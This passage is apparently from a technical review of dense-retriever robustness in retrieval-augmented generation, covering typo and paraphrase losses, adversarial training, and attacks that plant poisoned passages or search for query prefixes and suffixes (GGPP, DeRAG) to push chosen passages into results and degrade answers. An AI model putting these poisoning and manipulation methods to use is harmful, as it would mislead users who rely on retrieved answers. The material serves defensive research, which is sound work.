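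On the first dataset, the larger typo edits lowered the small encoder all-MiniLM's mean average precision, a measure of how near the top the right fact-check ranks, by 13.6 points. Of two models built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral lost 0.5 points and NV-Embed-v2 lost none. The task was easy for the stronger models, though. NV-Embed-v2 scored about 98 out of 100 on the unaltered claims, so the right fact-check may have been far enough ahead to keep its rank when the typos shifted the query's embedding.

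On the second dataset, which has more fact-checks and longer ones, the same edits lowered SFR-Embedding-Mistral's score by 4.2 points and NV-Embed-v2's by 3.0. Replacing every named person, place or organisation reduced their scores by 9.4 and 13.0 points, so a retriever can handle bad spelling well and still depend heavily on names.

Putting a claim in capitals lowered all-distilroberta's score on the first dataset by 35.4 points, because its tokeniser distinguishes upper and lower case, but did not affect all-MiniLM's. A single negation lowered sentence-t5-large's score by 27.2 points. Rewriting by a language model often improved the results there, by up to 5.3 points. A strong reranker recovered only part of what the weaker retrievers lost.

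Paraphrasing a text can change its embedding. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model rewrite texts used to test 16 embedding models, and asked people to rate how well a sample of the rewrites kept the meaning. For one of those models, the ratings correlated only weakly with how far the embedding moved (about −0.2 for most types of rewriting), and even rewrites rated faithful could move it substantially.

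On English data, the models lost an average of 8.4 points, or 4.6 excluding the tests that translate the text. These averages cover eight kinds of task, including judging how similar two sentences are, so they are less informative about retrieval than the April study.

Frank and Afli also found that larger models scored higher but kept a gap of about five points between original and rewritten text. In their earlier benchmark, *PTEB* (2025), the smallest of three Qwen3 models had the narrowest gap under paraphrasing. Two differences may explain why larger Qwen3 models were more stable in the April study. That study's gains from model size were clearest for typos, synonyms and missing function words, and weaker for paraphrases. It also reports losses as a percentage of the original score, and a constant five-point gap is a smaller percentage of a higher score.

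A retriever's configuration can matter as much as the model. The April study used each developer's recommended instruction, a short task description placed before the query. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) tested Qwen3 with conversational filler added to the collection. Without an instruction, filler reached the top ranks for all three model sizes, even when it made up only 1 percent of the collection. With an instruction, retrieval largely recovered. This experiment varied the documents rather than the query wording, but Qwen3's results under query variation may not hold if an operator leaves out the instruction.

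### Stability under planted passages

The April study also attacked the same eight retrievers with planted passages, optimising 50 passages per collection with the retrievers' own gradients. The table shows the typo losses alongside the percentage of queries for which a planted passage entered the top 20.

| Retriever | Typo loss, MS MARCO | Planted, MS MARCO | Planted, Natural Questions | Planted, HotpotQA |
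|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 42 | 89.3 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| DIVER | 27 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 27 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 24.1 |
| BGE-M3 | 17 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 6–12 | 0.7 | 14.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 | 6–12 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| GTE | 6–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On MS MARCO, retrievers that lose more performance to typos also tend to be more vulnerable to planted passages. The researchers don't correlate the two directly, but for the seven retrievers other than Contriever they compare each with the average cosine similarity between random pairs of passages, which is high when embeddings are crowded together. This similarity has a correlation of 0.91 with the typo loss and 0.91 with the success of planted passages, so those two must have a correlation of at least about 0.65 with each other.

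That result comes from seven models, four of which had planting rates below 1 percent, and the pattern is weaker on the other collections. Linq is among the most stable models under typos, yet a planted passage reached its top 20 for 43.8 percent of HotpotQA questions. Contriever's response to word order is an even clearer counterexample. It lost only about 3 percent on Natural Questions when two words changed places, but it was by far the easiest retriever to poison there. Its main weakness is that its inner-product score favors passage vectors with large magnitudes, which has little to do with how the user phrases a question.

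Crowded embeddings may be a sign of fragility without causing it. When the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out, their average similarity on FiQA fell from 0.80 to 0.14, but the model became no more stable under query variations.

The researchers can't explain GTE's zeros, which come from one attack method that may have failed to find good passages for this model. The cache attack by Zhang and colleagues had an easier task, but it usually succeeded against a much smaller GTE model, so belonging to the GTE family doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks.

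### From a small average loss to a targeted query

The April study doesn't test queries altered to retrieve a chosen passage. Separate studies of SFR-Embedding-Mistral, however, indicate that it was vulnerable to such queries even though typos reduced its average performance only slightly. Magomere and colleagues found that typos lowered its score by 0.5 to 4.2 points, while GGPP, the gradient-based prefix attack, got a chosen passage into the model's top ten for about 20 to 72 percent of questions, depending on the question set.

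The comparison is imperfect because GGPP was tested on small collections and some of its prefixes contain target names. But those names also illustrate a general limit of variation tests. The tests change a query's wording while keeping its meaning, so a retriever scores well when its results stay the same. Adding a second person's name changes the meaning, so the results should change too. Stability under typos and synonyms is therefore no reason to expect stability under added content.

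Meaningless additions are a fairer comparison, but their average effect can also mislead. Testing only random strings would have made the trained encoders in Gupta, Adami and Dolson's study look safe, although a search could find strings that disturbed them. The April study used five random seeds, which shows how stable the average is but tests at most five versions of each query for each kind of change. Replacing one letter of "bicycle" with another gives 175 possibilities, and a five-token prefix allows far more.

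A large average loss is more informative than a small one. The most harmful edit does at least as much damage as the average edit, so Contriever's 42 percent loss on MS MARCO means that someone who only wants to push the right passage down can often do it with a single typo. A small average loss rules out only easy success with random edits. To measure how well a retriever withstands targeted queries, a study would have to compare random edits with a search for harmful ones, using the same queries, number of added tokens and full-sized collection, and report Success@k for both.

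## Training retrievers to withstand altered queries

Retrievers handle altered queries badly partly because they were trained only on clean ones. Developers can alter some of the training queries, keep the passages that people marked as relevant to them, and train as before. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the alteration, which may be a random typo or the small change estimated from gradients to be most harmful. The main methods date from 2021 to 2024, and their developers tested them on encoders about the size of BERT, with roughly 110 million parameters, so the scores are not estimates for current retrievers.

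### Training on random typos

*Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2021) introduced typo-aware training. Each training query has a 50% chance of receiving one typo in one of its longer words. The typo can be an inserted, deleted or replaced letter, a swap of two neighbouring letters, or the substitution of a letter that is adjacent on the keyboard. The relevant passage stays the same, so training pushes the encoder to place the misspelled query near it.

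They trained on about 503,000 MS MARCO queries and tested on 6,980 others, using a measure called MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contains none, and MRR@10 is the average. After ordinary training, the retriever scored 0.296 on clean queries and 0.141 on misspelled ones, a loss of 52 percent. That left it only slightly ahead of BM25, which scored 0.120 on the misspelled queries. After typo-aware training, the scores were 0.300 and 0.219, a loss of 27 percent. (The paper's text gives 24.3 percent, but its table shows 27.0.)

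Typo-aware training reduced the losses with very little effort, since typos are easy to generate, and it didn't lower the score on clean queries. The largest remaining losses tended to come from typos in words that were essential to the query, while a typo in an unimportant word occasionally improved the ranking. Zhuang and Zuccon also found a real misspelling in the test data, "sydeny climate". Typo-aware training moved the relevant passage for that query from outside the top 1,000 to 127th place, which is still too low for a generator that reads ten passages.

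The training typos and the test typos came from the same five programs. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* has the same limitation, although its typos also include entries from a dictionary of common misspellings. Such tests show how well a retriever handles the kinds of errors it was trained on, but real users may make other kinds.

### Matching the ranking for the clean query

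Typo-aware training uses only the label, which identifies one correct passage. The encoder's ranking for the clean query also shows which other passages come close. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) train the encoder to reproduce that ranking when the query contains a typo, a method they call self-teaching.

Let q be the clean query, q′ the misspelled one, and s the similarity score. For each query, the method turns the scores of a list of candidate passages into probabilities:

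π(p | q) = exp s(q, p) / Σ exp s(q, pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The loss is then

L = −log π(p⁺ | q) + Σ π(p | q′) · log [ π(p | q′) / π(p | q) ].

The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss for the clean query. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. For example, if three passages have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the clean query but 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the misspelled one, the second term is 0.42. If training changes the misspelled query's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the second term falls to 0.02.

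An encoder could also reduce the second term by making its ranking for the clean query worse until it matched the ranking for the misspelled one. Zhuang and Zuccon therefore treat the clean probabilities in that term as constants when computing the gradient. They found that this made training more stable and slightly improved the results.

They also replaced BERT with CharacterBERT as the encoder. With BERT, one typo usually changes two or three tokens in a query that averages seven. CharacterBERT computes a single vector for each word from its letters, so a misspelled word still produces one vector. Encoding a query took only a millisecond longer. However, using CharacterBERT for queries and BERT for passages worked significantly worse than using CharacterBERT for both, so an operator who adopts it has to re-encode the whole collection.

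For a more realistic test, Zhuang and Zuccon created DL-Typo from 60 misspelled queries in an AOL search log, each paired with a manually corrected version. They judged the relevance of about 64 MS MARCO passages per query on average. The table gives MRR@10 for MS MARCO and nDCG@10 for DL-Typo.

| Encoder and training | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, random typos | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, real typos |
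|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| BERT, typo-aware | 0.325 | 0.215 | 0.737 | 0.408 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 0.725 | 0.433 |
| CharacterBERT, ordinary | 0.327 | 0.159 | 0.716 | 0.297 |
| CharacterBERT, typo-aware | 0.331 | 0.251 | 0.713 | 0.443 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |

The new encoder and self-teaching together nearly doubled the score on MS MARCO queries with typos, from 0.136 to 0.263. Adding typos to BERT's training data achieved most of that gain without either method, raising the score to 0.215. Changing the encoder without training on typos raised it only to 0.159.

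The best combination handled real typos less well than generated ones, losing 33 percent of its score on DL-Typo and 19 percent on MS MARCO. Ordinary BERT lost about 60 percent on both, so the two kinds of typo seem similarly harmful to a retriever not trained on typos. Part of what the encoder learned may therefore be specific to the programs that made the training typos, though the two test sets use different measures. With only 60 queries in DL-Typo, the best combination's lead over typo-aware BERT (0.473 to 0.408) isn't statistically significant.

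Making a retriever robust to typos only slightly reduces its performance on clean queries. CharacterBERT with self-teaching matched ordinary BERT on clean MS MARCO queries and scored 0.016 lower on the corrected DL-Typo queries, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored 0.190 higher on the misspelled DL-Typo queries. At those scores, it performs better overall if more than about 8 percent of queries contain typos.

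Microsoft's commercial spell-checker, placed in front of ordinary BERT, did better than any of this training. It raised the score on real typos to 0.716, close to the score on the corrected queries. A simple rule-based checker did about as well as self-teaching on the real typos, but it lowered the clean MS MARCO score from about 0.325 to 0.276 by changing words that were already right. Training on typos makes most sense where a developer has no good spell-checker for the language or subject, or doesn't want to maintain a second component.

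### Several misspellings at once

Another approach compares queries with each other. Training pulls a query q towards a misspelled variant q′ and away from other queries q⁻, using the ordinary contrastive loss:

L(q, q′) = −log [ exp s(q, q′) / ( exp s(q, q′) + Σ exp s(q, q⁻) ) ].

Each step uses one variant, which the program samples from a larger set. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, use all K variants in the same step:

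L = −(1/K) Σₖ log [ exp s(q, q′ₖ) / ( exp s(q, q′ₖ) + Σ exp s(q, q⁻) ) ].

Suppose a query has a similarity of 3 to one variant, 1 to a second variant, and 1 to one unrelated query. The loss is 0.13 for the first variant and 0.69 for the second, and the new method uses their average, 0.41. The old method would use one of the two values at random, which also averages 0.41 over many steps. Both methods therefore optimize the same objective on average. The new one differs mainly in using more memory and giving a steadier training signal, which alone suggests a modest improvement.

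Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas applied the idea to three existing methods. The first is the query comparison just described. The second, dual learning, trains the retriever to find the right query for a passage as well as the right passage for a query. The third, from *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023), adds self-teaching in both directions to dual learning. Each table cell gives the original method's score, then its score with up to 40 variants used together, on the same measures as before. An ordinary retriever scored 0.331, 0.140, 0.677 and 0.264 in the same tests.

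| Method | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, random typos | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, real typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query comparison | 0.321 / 0.322 | 0.170 / 0.178 | 0.659 / 0.652 | 0.284 / 0.290 |
| Dual learning | 0.332 / 0.335 | 0.140 / 0.213 | 0.679 / 0.699 | 0.269 / 0.347 |
| Dual learning with self-teaching | 0.334 / 0.335 | 0.259 / 0.261 | 0.681 / 0.687 | 0.412 / 0.426 |

Dual learning's large gain came mostly from adding typos to training, since the original version trained only on clean queries. Where the original version already trained on typos, the gain on MS MARCO was 0.008 or less. On DL-Typo, the gain from 0.412 to 0.426 was statistically significant, but the gain from 0.284 to 0.290 was not. None of the changes noticeably reduced performance on clean queries.

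Adding more misspelled variants of each training query soon brought little improvement. With the strongest method, the MS MARCO score on misspelled queries was 0.251 with one variant per query, 0.260 with ten and 0.261 with forty. The encoder apparently learned little more from further examples generated by the same typo programs.

Newer retrievers have less need for typo training. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026), one typo lowered the nDCG@10 of the three general-purpose large models by 6 to 12 percent on MS MARCO. The best typo-trained BERT retriever of 2024 lost 22 percent in MRR@10. The two tests used different metrics and typo-generating programs, but an operator worried about misspelled queries would probably do better to adopt a recent model than to retrain an old one.

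Synonyms are now a larger problem than typos, and the same training methods could in principle use synonyms instead. But programs that substitute synonyms often change a question's meaning while its training label stays the same, so training on their output would teach the retriever to return the same passages for different questions.

### Small worst-case steps in embedding space

Random typos are mostly not the worst ones. Adversarial training instead looks for a change that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains on the result. Searching over words is slow, so the usual shortcut is to change the numbers that represent them. Let e be a token's input embedding and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The fast gradient step is

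δ = ε · g / ‖g‖,

which is a move of length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A common variant, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses only the sign of each coordinate of g.

For example, let e = (0.2, 0.5), g = (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.1. The length of g is 0.5, so δ = (0.06, −0.08) and the new embedding is (0.26, 0.42). The loss should rise by about g · δ = 0.05. A step of the same length at right angles to g would barely change the loss, and a step in a random direction would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. With the sign variant, δ is (0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by about 0.07 because the step is longer.

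Training then minimises the loss at the shifted embeddings, usually along with the loss at the original ones. Each update needs one extra pass through the network to find g, which takes far less computation than searching for harmful words. FGSM training can improve BERT-based retrievers on both ordinary queries and queries with typos, inside and outside the subject areas of the training data.

This helps with typos even though the shifted embedding usually belongs to no token at all. The training probably works by making the encoder smoother, so that its output changes less when its input changes. This would help with many small disturbances, whatever their source, but there is no guarantee for large ones, since the training has tested the encoder only within a distance of ε from real queries and only in the direction that one gradient indicated.

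### Training on altered documents

More recent work on adversarial training has focused on documents. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) uses a retrieval model to extract counterfactual passages from a document, then trains the retriever contrastively with them. A counterfactual comparison shows how a document's score would change if part of its text were different. This training could help a retriever base its scores on the relevant part of a document, but it does not train the encoder on altered queries.

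Developers can also use an attack to generate training examples. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment with 7,000 pairs of MS MARCO queries and relevant documents. The researchers made one adversarial document from each relevant one, then trained a retriever called SimLM to rank the adversarial documents below the genuine ones. The attack's success rate in reaching first place fell by an average of 7.9 percent in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 50 percent to about 46 percent. Ordinary retrieval improved by a negligible 0.002 in nDCG@10. The protection is slight, but the researchers call the experiment preliminary, and more examples or repeated rounds of attack and training might do better.

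*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports more favourable results. The researchers compared ordinary and adversarial training across several model sizes and amounts of training data, measuring the contrastive loss on lists that contained nine adversarial examples. Adversarial training made the retrievers significantly more robust at every size. It also made robustness predictable from model and data size, which it was not after ordinary training. So a developer can't assume that a larger model will resist attacks without adversarial training. The practical benefit is hard to judge, however, because a lower loss doesn't show how often an adversarial example still reaches the top ten.

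Adversarial training can also make a model worse at its ordinary task. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) addresses this trade-off by adding a term to the loss, but leaves defence against "other or unseen attacks" to future work. Evidence that a method protects against one document attack does not establish that it protects against another, let alone against altered queries.

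Changing the model's structure hasn't provided an easy alternative. In the April 2026 study, the researchers modified a GPT-type retriever so that each token's vector could also depend on later tokens, but this didn't consistently make it more robust.

### Why a searched prefix is harder to train against

Zhuang and Zuccon tested their trained retrievers on misspelled queries, as did Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas. Neither pair tested prefixes or suffixes that an attacker had found by search, so their results don't show whether typo training helps against attacks such as GGPP, which uses gradients to choose a prefix, or DeRAG, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose a suffix. There are several reasons to expect limited protection.

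Typos differ from adversarial prefixes and suffixes mainly in how many changes are possible and who chooses among them. The number of altered tokens can be similar, since a typo typically changes two or three of BERT's tokens and DeRAG's successful suffixes averaged about the same number on its harder collections. A seven-letter word has only about 400 versions with a single typo of the kinds used in training, so forty variants per query are a reasonable sample. Five-token prefixes are far too numerous to sample that way. Typo training includes none of them, and an attacker can search for the ones that the encoder handles worst.

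CharacterBERT has no special defence against added words either. It gives a misspelled word a vector close to that of the intended word, but a correctly spelled added word gets its own vector. CharacterBERT also accepts any string of letters, so an attacker would have more strings to choose from than with BERT's fixed vocabulary.

Embedding-space training is limited in a different way because it moves the embeddings of tokens already in the query, while a prefix adds new tokens. If an encoder again averages token vectors and a five-token question has an average of (1, 0), training that shifts each vector by at most 0.1 also moves the average by at most 0.1. Adding five tokens whose average is (0.2, 0.98) moves the question's average to (0.60, 0.49), a distance of 0.63. The distance may be larger in a real encoder, where a prefix also affects the vectors of the question's own tokens.

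A larger ε doesn't solve this. At 0.63, the training would cover the altered query, but it would also cover many genuine questions. For example, a question with the vector (0.60, 0.45) is 0.60 from the original. Its cosine similarity is 0.96 to a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.95 to the original question's passage at (0.95, 0.31), so the retriever should rank the first passage higher. Training with the larger ε would push it to rank the second higher.

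The same conflict arises with words. A typo normally leaves the question unchanged, so the original label is still right. An added name, as in some of GGPP's prefixes, may change the question, and a retriever trained to ignore such names would do badly when a user asks about two people. Training it to ignore meaningless strings would be safer, but an attacker could then search only for prefixes made of ordinary words.

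Self-teaching could still provide a starting point for a more direct defence. At each step, the developer would search for the prefix a that changes the ranking most, and train on

L = −log π(p⁺ | q) + maxₐ KL( π(· | a + q) ‖ π(· | q) ),

where KL is the same divergence as before and a + q is the question with the prefix in front. This would replace the random typo with the worst prefix that the search could find.

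To discourage promotion of a chosen passage, the developer would have to add that passage to the training candidates. In Zhuang and Zuccon's setup, each training query has one relevant passage and 127 others, so an attacker's target, chosen from 8.8 million passages, would almost never be among them. The prefix could then bring the target to first place without changing the 128 candidates' scores relative to one another, and the second term would be zero.

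The search would also be slow. DeRAG's faster version takes 40 to 51 seconds per query, so finding one suffix for each of MS MARCO's 503,000 training queries would take about 230 to 300 days on one machine. A set of 7,000 queries, the size of the SimLM experiment, would take three or four days, and a developer could shorten this with a cruder search or more machines. But the encoder changes during training, so suffixes found at the start would soon stop being the most harmful, and the developer would have to repeat the search.

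A retriever trained to withstand adversarial suffixes should be tested with new suffixes generated against it after training. Suffixes made for one encoder often fail on another, so almost any retraining might defeat an old set, even if new ones were just as easy to find. The test should also include a search without gradients, because adversarial training can make gradients a poor guide to harmful changes without removing those changes. GGPP, which relies on gradients, might then fail on a retriever that DeRAG, which does not, could still manipulate.

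## What a manipulated retrieval does to the answer

No training method has made a retriever robust to every altered query, so some altered queries will still retrieve the wrong passages. The harm depends on the generator, which may still answer correctly, refuse to answer, or repeat something false.

### Three routes to a worse answer

Suppose someone asks when a museum opened, and an attacker adds a few words to the question. The added words can make the answer worse by three routes:

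- **Missing passage:** the retriever no longer returns the passage that gives the date.
- **Wrong passage:** the retriever returns a passage about another museum, and the generator takes the date from there.
- **Disturbed generator:** the passages are the same as before, but the added words confuse the generator, which normally reads the altered question too.

One attack can use several routes. PIDP-Attack, for example, filled the top five with planted passages and also changed what the generator was asked.

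An experimenter can separate the retriever's share of the damage from the generator's by varying the question and the passages independently. Let A(q, D) be the answer score when the generator reads question q and passages D, and let q′ be the altered question and D′ the passages it retrieves. Then

A(q, D) − A(q′, D′) = [A(q, D) − A(q, D′)] + [A(q, D′) − A(q′, D′)].

The first bracket is the drop in score caused by the changed passages, and the second is the drop caused by the changed wording. If the scores are 80 for A(q, D), 60 for A(q, D′) and 55 for A(q′, D′), the passages account for 20 points of the drop and the wording for 5. To tell how much of the 20 points comes from missing the right passage and how much from retrieving a wrong one, the experimenter has to remove the right passage or add a wrong one by hand.

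### What the model learned in training

An attack can succeed against the retriever without affecting the user if the model learned the answer in training and still gives it without the right passage. If the model has learned the answers to a fraction c of the questions, and uses them a fraction f of the time when the passages don't help, it will answer about c · f of the questions correctly without the right passage.

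In one small test, f was zero. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions, mostly about well-known people and places. The model was instructed to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply that it lacked information. It was right 83.7 percent of the time with no passages and a different prompt that let it use its own knowledge, and 77.6 percent of the time with normally retrieved passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it always refused to answer. An attacker who got only irrelevant passages retrieved could therefore have stopped this system from answering, but wouldn't have misled anyone.

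Fasolino also edited the retrieved passages to make false statements. Of the questions the model had answered correctly from the unedited passages, it no longer answered 35.7 percent correctly when one passage was edited, and 72.0 percent when all three were. Many of these failures were refusals. With three edited passages, the model declined to answer in 62.9 percent of runs and repeated a false detail in 15.2 percent, sometimes both. The test combines the missing-passage and wrong-passage routes because each edit replaces a true statement with a false one.

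The opposite instruction can recover some of the unused knowledge. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted five false passages for each question and left the question unaltered. They compared a neutral prompt with a sceptical one, which told the model to use its own judgement if the passages seemed wrong. The table gives F1 scores in percent for Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever. F1 combines precision and recall. Here precision appears to be the share of attempted answers that were right, and recall the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers F1 less than a wrong answer does.

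| Generator | Neutral prompt | Sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 75.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4 | 44.9 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.7 | 28.1 |

Retrieval was the same under both prompts, so the 25-point gain for GPT-4 came from the instruction alone. The weaker models gained little or nothing, probably because they knew fewer of the answers or were worse at judging when to trust them. Even with the sceptical prompt, the models did worse with false passages than with no retrieval.

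The same retrieval failure can have no visible effect on answers with one prompt and cause complete failure with another. An answer score under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the score with no passages and the exact instruction in the prompt.

### DeRAG's effect on answers

Wang and Yu tested whether DeRAG, their evolutionary search for a suffix, also damages answers. They first had a generator answer 500 questions from NQ-Open and 500 from SQuAD, a set of questions with short factual answers, using the normal top ten passages for each question. They then searched for a five-token suffix that would bring an unrelated target passage into the top ten and, if that worked, into first place. The table groups the questions by how high the target passage ranked. The question counts are calculated from the published percentages.

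| Outcome | SQuAD questions | SQuAD exact match | NQ-Open questions | NQ-Open exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 500 | 0.322 | 500 | 0.782 |
| Target in first place | 57 | 0.053 | 42 | 0.619 |
| Target in top ten, not first | 210 | 0.162 | 457 | 0.670 |
| Target outside top ten | 233 | 0.348 | 1 | 1.000 |
| All questions after the attack | 500 | 0.236 | 500 | 0.666 |

The average for SQuAD after the attack is each group's score weighted by its share of the questions:

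0.114 × 0.053 + 0.420 × 0.162 + 0.466 × 0.348 = 0.236.

The number of correct answers fell from 161 to 118 on SQuAD and from 391 to 333 on NQ-Open. ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, fell by similar proportions, so the losses aren't just due to the strictness of exact match.

These averages are a fair comparison because they cover the same 500 questions before and after the attack. The groups contain different questions, sorted by the outcome of the search, so the gap between the baseline of 0.322 and the 0.053 for first-place targets does not show that the attack destroyed five answers in six. The 233 SQuAD questions on which the attack failed scored 0.348, above the baseline. A meaningless suffix is unlikely to have improved the answers, so those questions were probably easier to begin with, which would make the others harder.

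A rough correction assumes that the suffixes changed nothing in the failed group, so its 81 correct answers were also correct before the attack. That leaves 80 correct answers for the other 267 questions, a baseline of 0.300. After the attack, 37 of those questions were answered correctly, or 0.139. On that assumption, the successful attacks reduced the number of correct answers by slightly more than half. The baseline for the 57 first-place questions alone is unknown and could be much lower than 0.300.

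The suffix could have damaged the answers by bringing in an unrelated passage, by pushing out the right one, or by affecting the generator directly, since the generator presumably read it too. The experiment doesn't separate these three routes. Wang and Yu attribute the damage to the unrelated passage and conclude that operators must keep such passages out of the top ten. However, one irrelevant passage among ten seems unlikely to do so much harm by itself. A suffix that lifts an unrelated passage to the top may well have pushed the right one out, which would explain the damage at least as well. Checking this would require grouping the scores by whether the right passage was still in the top ten, rather than by where the unrelated passage ranked.

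The target passages were also irrelevant rather than false, so the experiment shows that answers got worse but does not show whether an attacker could choose the new answer. A refusal, a guess and a detail copied from the unrelated passage count equally as failures.

The loss on NQ-Open may be smaller partly because the generator could answer some questions without the retrieved passages. These questions came from the dataset's public training portion, which could have been in the generator's training data.

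### Testing each component under ordinary rewording

Ordinary rewording is easier to study than adversarial manipulation because it doesn't require first finding a query that misleads the retriever. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers and generators separately and then together. They used questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and searched the full collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 14.9 million passages, respectively.

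They changed each question in five ways and produced five versions for each kind of change. GPT-4o made the questions wordier, more formal or more ambiguous. For example, an ambiguous version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" was "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" A program made the other two kinds of change by adding typos from neighbouring keys to 10 or 25 percent of the words. Results on the ambiguous questions need some caution because GPT-4o was told to make them unclear to answer, so a system that does worse on them may be responding reasonably to a worse question.

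The table shows Recall@5 in percent. One version of BM25 searches only the text of each passage, and the other also searches its title.

| Collection and retriever | Original | Wordier | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE-base | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 58.6 | 52.1 | 56.6 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 31.0 |
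| Natural Questions, BM25 (text) | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 (text and title) | 38.9 | 30.4 | 37.7 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 19.7 |
| HotpotQA, BGE-base | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 60.8 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 56.4 | 53.4 | 39.1 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 (text) | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 (text and title) | 58.0 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 37.4 |
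| BioASQ, BGE-base | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, Contriever | 34.9 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| BioASQ, BM25 (text) | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| BioASQ, BM25 (text and title) | 39.3 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 30.3 | 32.4 | 29.0 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that dense retrievers handle extra words better and BM25 handles typos better. The table clearly supports the first claim. On BioASQ, wordier questions reduced recall by 45 percent for the text-only BM25 and by only 8 percent for BGE-base. Support for the second claim depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the original score. On Natural Questions, BM25 lost fewer points to typos than BGE-base, but it started from a lower score and lost a larger share of it (28 against 23 percent with the milder typos). On BioASQ, the text-only BM25 lost more by both measures.

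The generators were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their answers were scored with Match. Each generator was tested in three settings. In the closed-book setting, it received the question without any passages. In the oracle setting, it received only correct passages, whatever the wording of the question. In the end-to-end setting, it received the top five passages that the retriever found for the reworded question. The first two settings isolate the rewording's direct effect on the generator, because the rewording can't change the passages. The third adds the effect of correct passages that the retriever misses.

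Typos sharply lowered scores in the closed-book setting, but the generators mostly recovered when given the correct passages (the oracle setting), particularly at the 10 percent level. Ambiguity lowered scores in both settings. Extra words barely affected scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but drastically lowered them on BioASQ, even in the oracle setting. A generator's closed-book score didn't predict how well it used passages. Mistral did best in the oracle setting, although its closed-book performance varied by dataset.

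To find out which component explained the end-to-end losses, the researchers took the change in the end-to-end answer score for each reworded question and correlated it with the changes in Recall@5, the closed-book score and the oracle score. The table gives the correlations for Llama with BGE-base.

| Dataset and component | Wordier | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
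| Natural Questions, retrieval | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Natural Questions, oracle | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ, retrieval | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BioASQ, closed-book | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| BioASQ, oracle | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

On Natural Questions, answers changed mainly where retrieval changed, for all twelve combinations of retriever and generator. On BioASQ, typos also affected answers mostly through retrieval, but the effects of wordiness, formality and ambiguity followed the generator's own sensitivity to those changes more closely. The BioASQ pattern was less general, because the effect of formality followed retrieval more closely for all three generators when Contriever or BM25 replaced BGE-base.

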